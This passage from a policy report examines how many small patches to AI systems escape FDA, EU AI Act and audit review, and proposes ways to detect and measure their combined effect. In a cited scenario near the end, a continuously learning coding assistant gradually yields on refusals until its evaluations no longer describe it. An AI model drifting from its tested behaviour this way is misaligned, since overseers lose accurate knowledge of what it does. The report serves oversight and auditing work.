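| Question about the change | If yes, a new clearance is |
|---|---|
| Does it only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? | Unlikely to be necessary |
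| Does it only return the device to its cleared specification? | Unlikely to be necessary |
| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that existing safeguards don't control? | Probably necessary |
| Does it add or change a safeguard needed to prevent serious harm? | Probably necessary |
| Could it significantly affect clinical performance? | Probably necessary |

A manufacturer that changes a medical device in response to adverse events, intending to make it significantly safer, will probably need a new clearance even if nothing else about the change would require one. Incident-driven patches to devices therefore get more scrutiny than routine maintenance, whereas chatbot developers under pressure tend to give such patches less. A repair that only makes the device meet its cleared specification is usually exempt. That exemption would be hard to apply to a language model, because no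 specification defines the right reply to every message.

The guidance also allows a manufacturer to make several changes without a new clearance, but each time it should compare the modified device with the version the FDA most recently cleared, not with the version before the latest change. Once the cumulative effect crosses the threshold, the manufacturer should apply for a new clearance. If it makes several changes at once, it should assess each separately and then all of them together. The new application should also describe the smaller changes made since the last clearance, in as much detail as the original application.

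Two of the FDA's warnings apply especially to chatbots. The first is that changes to software with a planned, modular structure are less likely to have unintended effects elsewhere than changes to code without clear boundaries, and a system prompt has no internal boundaries. The second is that traditional statistics can't give the probability of a software failure, so a device manufacturer that can't estimate the overall probability of harm should judge the risk by severity alone. A chatbot developer can estimate the rates of common failures by sampling conversations, but it has much the same problem as the device manufacturer with very rare ones.

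### Predetermined change control plans

Applying again for every significant change would be slow for a manufacturer that retrains its software regularly. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative for makers of AI-enabled devices. A *predetermined change control plan* lists the modifications the manufacturer intends to make, describes the methods it will use to develop, test and release them, and assesses their impact. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed modifications without a new application for each. Some modifications still require a new application, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

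These plans suit planned upgrades better than incident-driven patches. A manufacturer can describe in advance how it will retrain on each year's new scans, but not how it will repair a fault nobody has found. At most, it can define a permitted range of changes, such as letting staff adjust an alarm threshold between two values.

The full guidance also calls for manufacturers to consider how the planned modifications affect one another and what their combined effect will be. This is sensible, but manufacturers have to do it before making any of the modifications, and a written forecast would have been little use in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, where the effect of the same training data depended on the order of the rounds. Manufacturers also need to test each modified version against a fixed baseline.

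### Substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act imposes its strictest product rules on "high-risk" systems, including software for screening job applicants and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

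CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, explains how the Act treats later changes. A *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. A customer who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

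Because the definition excludes planned changes, providers have more freedom to change a system later if they describe future changes broadly in the initial assessment. The Act expressly exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them. This exemption can serve the same purpose as the FDA's change control plans.

CERRE illustrates the uncertainty with a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. If the retailer starts using the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify:

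- retraining the system on the last 12 months of applications, which may alter its accuracy for different groups
- adjusting the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off for the shortlist, using controls the vendor provides
- replacing the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version

The second change could affect who gets an interview more than a major software release would, even though it alters neither the code nor the training data.

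Reviewing one product at a time can also miss how a change in one product affects another. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first system's vendor recalibrates it on newer patients, and its accuracy for elderly people improves. The update follows a plan the vendor declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward system was set up for the old estimates and may now raise alarms too late for some patients, although nobody has changed it. The furniture shop's refund error was a smaller version of this problem, since the second model became wrong when the shop corrected the first.

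CERRE cites the EU's general guide to product rules, under which, after a substantial modification, providers need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification didn't affect. That works well for a machine with a new motor guard, but showing that some aspect of a language model was unaffected may itself require most of the tests.

The Act's technical documentation should at least preserve the history of changes. Annex IV, which lists the required contents, includes a description of relevant changes the provider makes over the system's life and any changes it determined in advance. An inspector could use these descriptions to find accumulated patches. However, a duty to describe changes is weaker than a duty to measure their combined effect, which CERRE says regulators might add. It suggests a periodic check on whether a series of small updates, none substantial alone, has become substantial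 in total. CERRE presents this check as a backstop to a lenient approach to routine updates, and warns that it would add to providers' costs.

As of June 2026, the European Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission has since issued guidance on the same term in the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. The guidance, announced on 27 July 2026 in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, includes 67 practical examples. According to CERRE, the main consideration in the earlier draft was whether an update brought risks that the manufacturer's original assessment had not anticipated, such as a new kind of attack. CERRE recommends using this method for AI but not the thresholds, because the Act covers only security.

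### The postponement and older systems

The European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

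The regulation also clarifies an exemption for older systems. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant change to the design after that date ends the exemption, and the provider must then comply in full.

This gives providers a reason to prefer small patches, which add complexity in Lehman's terms, to a redesign that would hold it down. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could spend years correcting it one complaint at a time, and might keep its exemption by arguing that no single correction was significant. A competitor that replaced its accumulated patches with a cleaner version would lose the exemption and have to comply in full. Regulators could reduce this incentive by comparing the current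 design with the design on the exemption date instead of with the previous release.

The same regulation dropped the Commission's power to impose a standard template for monitoring AI systems after sale. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, and could use it to ask providers for a running total of changes.

### General-purpose models

The models behind ChatGPT and Claude come under a separate part of the AI Act. Their providers have had to keep technical documentation up to date since August 2025, but the models are not high-risk systems in themselves. They have no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline, so CERRE concludes that the rules on substantial modification don't apply to them in the same way. A company that builds a recruitment tool on such a model can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the model's purpose,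 even if it doesn't change the model itself.

The Commission uses computing power to help decide when someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm article, describes the threshold as one third of the computing power used to train the original. The threshold is a proxy for a significant change in the model's capabilities, generality or risks.

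A threshold of one third of the original model's training compute is a poor measure of accumulated patches. Arif and colleagues trained their toxicity patch in about 1.7 hours of GPU time. If the original model had taken 180,000 GPU-hours to train, a company could add about 35,000 such patches before reaching the threshold, even if regulators counted them all together. New system prompts and filters use no training compute, so they would never count toward it.

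Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can also follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers, the Code calls for a Model Report that includes the system prompt, the principles the model should follow and the topics on which it should refuse requests. The Code also asks developers to update the report if a change materially undermines their reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. In principle this covers accumulated patches, because the test is whether those reasons still hold, however small the latest patch is. But it depends on the developer noticing that many small changes have together undermined them.

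### Ten patches under each regime

Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes in brain scans. At its official review, the software finds 95% of strokes. Doctors complain about false alarms, so the company makes ten patches over a year. Each patch removes some false alarms but lowers the detection rate by 0.4 percentage points. The company counts a loss as significant only if it is 2 points or more, so it approves every patch. After the tenth, the software finds 91% of strokes and misses 90 in every 1,000, up from 50.

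| Regime | Basis for comparison | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, no change control plan | The most recently cleared version | New application at the fifth patch, when the loss reaches 2 points |
| FDA, plan with a minimum detection rate of 94% | The fixed minimum | The third patch falls outside the plan |
| FDA, plan that compares each version with the last | The previous version | All ten patches pass |
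| AI Act, system first sold after August 2028 | The initial conformity assessment, with no clear rule for adding up changes | Uncertain |
| AI Act, system first sold before August 2028 | The original design | Exempt unless the changes amount to a significant change in design |
| AI Act, general-purpose model altered by a customer | A third of the original training compute | The customer doesn't become the provider of a new model |

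The first row applies only if the company made none of the patches in response to an adverse event, because such a patch could require a new application at once. The row also doesn't show that the cumulative rule limits the loss between clearances but not the total loss across them. If the FDA clears the software after the fifth patch, the basis for comparison falls to 93%, and the next application is not due until the tenth. Feng and colleagues' simulations of bio-creep suggest keeping the original version as a second point of comparison.

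For a system sold after August 2028, the outcome depends on how regulators read the words "a change". If they judge each patch separately, none is substantial, but if they compare the whole altered system with the version that was assessed, the fifth patch could trigger a new assessment, as in the US. CERRE's periodic check would catch the decline at the next review, which would come after all ten patches if reviews were annual. The company would also have to correct its instructions for use, where the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy. EU medical device law has its own tests for software changes, so even a system exempt from the AI Act would still face some regulation.

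The furniture shop's chatbot doesn't appear in the table because customer service is not a high-risk use and the shop's patches don't change the model's training. The chatbot's rate of unsafe replies could rise from 0.8% to 2.1% without triggering any of these reviews.

### An audit for accumulation

A company can commission its own review where no regulator requires one. Suppose the furniture shop has 30 active patches by December and hires an auditor.

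The auditor first picks 100 recent conversations at random and compares the text, filters and settings that produced each reply with the approved configuration on record. If all 100 match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of conversations ran on an unrecorded configuration. That may not be good enough, since a sample of this size would miss an old prompt used in one conversation in 500 about 82% of the time. So the auditor also searches the code for every place from which text can reach the model. Such a search might have found the old instructions that xAI accidentally reactivated in Grok.

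An audit should list the active patches, with the incident behind each, the person responsible and the date of the next review. Patches that nobody can explain should be tested first. Deleting them immediately would be a mistake, because they may still be masking a fault.

The auditor then runs the February baseline and the current system on the same new set of questions, and replays every past incident several times on the current system. The replays can reveal a patch that is still installed but no longer works, as happened to the first toxicity prefix when Arif and colleagues stacked other prefixes on it.

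Finally, the auditor checks combinations of patches that nobody has tested. There are 4,060 possible groups of three, so the auditor can only draw some at random and, for each, write a conversation to which all three patches apply, like the one with the parent and the wobbling bunk bed. If 1% of the groups contain a conflict, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 300, provided the conversations expose the conflicts. The auditor would expect to find only about three of the 40 or so conflicts, but sampling is still a reasonable way to learn whether such faults are common.

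Existing standards cover only part of this audit.

| Step | Basis in existing standards | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Check the running system against its records | ISO 10007 and NIST's configuration controls | Searching for every source of text that reaches a model |
| List active patches with reason and owner | Records of changes in both; NIST's inventory can also name who is responsible for a component | A separate list of patches still in force, with review dates |
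| Compare behaviour with an old baseline | NIST includes keeping earlier baselines for rollback | Rerunning the old baseline on new questions |
| Retest past incidents | General requirements to test changes | Replaying every incident at each audit |
| Sample untested combinations | None specific to patches | The whole step |

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, calls for internal audits, control of planned changes and a review of the consequences of unintended ones. But it applies to management systems, so a company could be certified for sound procedures while one of its chatbots was running on an outdated prompt. A certificate therefore doesn't replace an inspection of the product.

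The auditor also needs enough independence to report bad news. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the part of the Code that divides responsibility for the most serious risks into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The same division would work for patches, with the engineer who owns a patch keeping it up to date and someone else checking whether it still works.

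Outsiders can't yet audit much of how a deployed system has changed. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their leading products. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese companies published none for their frontier systems. The institute counted up to four logged prompt updates for a single Claude model. A published prompt also covers only one of a system's configuration items.

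No incident report, recall filing or outside review described here lists all the active patches in a developer's system and tests them together. NHTSA came closest when it asked Waymo for every change since 2020 that might relate to school buses, but its request covered only one hazard, and the answers are not public.

### Detecting unannounced changes

A customer who rents a model can't inspect its configuration, but can test for changes by repeating the same questions many times and comparing how often each answer appears with earlier results. One different answer doesn't prove that the model has changed, because language models generate text partly at random. But an unchanged model gives each answer at a fairly stable rate over many repetitions, and a change to its weights, prompt or sampling code will often shift some of those rates.

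Suppose a customer asks a model to name a colour 200 times in March, and it says blue 124 times. In April it says blue 90 times out of 200, a fall from 62% to 45%. The standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so the fall of 17 points is 3.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 comparisons, so the customer can be fairly sure that something changed.

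Detecting smaller shifts requires many more answers. The table shows the probability of detecting a fall from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| True fall in one answer's share | 200 answers per month | 2,000 answers per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7% | 24% |
| 5 points | 17% | 89% |
| 10 points | 52% | Over 99% |
| 20 points | 98% | Over 99% |

Longer replies rarely repeat word for word, so the customer needs a measure of how similar two texts are. One method is a *permutation test*. The customer collects 50 replies from each month and calculates how much more the replies resemble others from the same month than those from the other month. A program then shuffles the month labels 1,000 times and repeats the calculation after each shuffle. If the real labels produce a bigger gap than 990 of the shuffled sets, the two months probably differ. Cacioli similarly used shuffled labels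 to check comparisons between known model versions.

Many informal checks are too small for any such test. Chishti and colleagues ran a prompt at most five times a day. With five runs a day, even a drop from five passes on one day to two on another would not be statistically significant, because differences that large arise by chance about 17% of the time. Quick tests with one-word answers could also have missed the change that Kirgis and colleagues found in ChatGPT-5, because it appeared in long conversations.

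The most serious limit is that a change may affect only some requests. A new filter for dangerous chemicals, for example, would have no effect on questions about colours. When Anthropic's misrouting fault began, it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, so a batch of 200 tests would have included one or two affected requests. Even when the fault peaked at 16% of requests, a 10-point shift in the affected answers would have moved the overall share by only 1.6 points.

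Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A customer who tests every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and needs a threshold of about 0.1% to reduce that chance to 5%. Even a genuine alarm doesn't show what changed or whether it did any harm. The provider might have altered the weights, moved the customer into an A/B test or simply updated the date in the system prompt.

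Providers could make most of the work of detecting changes unnecessary by attaching to each reply an identifier that changes whenever any configuration item does. They would not have to reveal the contents of the prompt or filter. Customers would know when to rerun their own tests, although they would have to trust the provider that the identifier covers every item.

### Why a safety case goes out of date

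A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Suppose the furniture shop argues that at most one in 1,000 dangerous questions will lead to dangerous advice. Its February tests show that the model answers one in 100 such questions badly and that the filter misses one in ten bad answers. If the two failures are independent, the combined rate is 1/100 × 1/10, or one in 1,000.

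Later the shop rewrites an instruction to reduce unnecessary refusals, which doubles the model's failure rate to two in 100. The exception for leather cleaning triples the filter's failure rate to three in ten. The first change alone would raise the combined rate to two in 1,000, and the second alone would raise it to three in 1,000. Together they raise it to six in 1,000, because the failure rates multiply.

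The real figure could be worse, because the shop made both changes to help people with cleaning questions. The questions most likely to get past the model may now be the ones the filter lets through. In the extreme case, the filter would miss every bad answer and the rate would be 20 in 1,000. Separate retests of the model and the filter would give accurate figures for each but still leave the shop with the wrong total, because its argument assumed that the two fail independently, and testing either one alone doesn't measure that.

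*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) raises concerns about models that update their weights while people use them. An evaluator tests one model, but users then encounter a series of slightly different ones. In one scenario, users often push back when a coding assistant refuses a request, and most have legitimate reasons. The assistant learns to give way more readily, until the original tests of its refusals no longer describe its behaviour. Here the training process itself produces Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary.

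The article acknowledges that leading models don't yet learn continuously, and it treats an evaluation of a model with fixed weights as valid until the next update. That is too generous for a deployed product, because changes to prompts and software can also alter its behavior. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 all altered the tool's behavior without changing the weights. A series of such patches makes an evaluation outdated in steps, whereas continuous learning would do so gradually.

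One response it suggests is a *drift bound*, a limit on how far a system can move from the version that evaluators tested without a new evaluation. Because the limit applies to the total distance, many small steps would eventually reach it. Choosing what to measure is difficult. A limit on the size of weight changes would have treated Anand's harmful edits the same as the almost harmless random changes of equal size. A limit based on behaviour is more relevant, but it covers only behaviour that somebody tests.

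The article also suggests detailed logs of updates, ongoing certification, and keeping the components that enforce safety separate from those that learn. Another idea is to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact after each update. This could reveal damage before it shows in the model's answers, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concedes that the necessary tools don't exist. Such checks would also be of little use for detecting a change to a filter or routing rule outside the model.

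A developer can start by using ordinary records to list the configuration items that each claim in the safety case depends on. When someone changes the leather exception, the claims about the filter and about independence lapse until staff have retested them, but a claim about how the shop stores customers' addresses still stands. The method works less well for the system prompt, since nearly every claim about the model's replies depends on it and a one-sentence edit would suspend most of the case. For those claims, the shop could set an expiry date or a maximum number of patches, such as three months or ten changes, after which it must repeat the full tests against the February baseline. An edit made after a serious incident would still need its own tests immediately.
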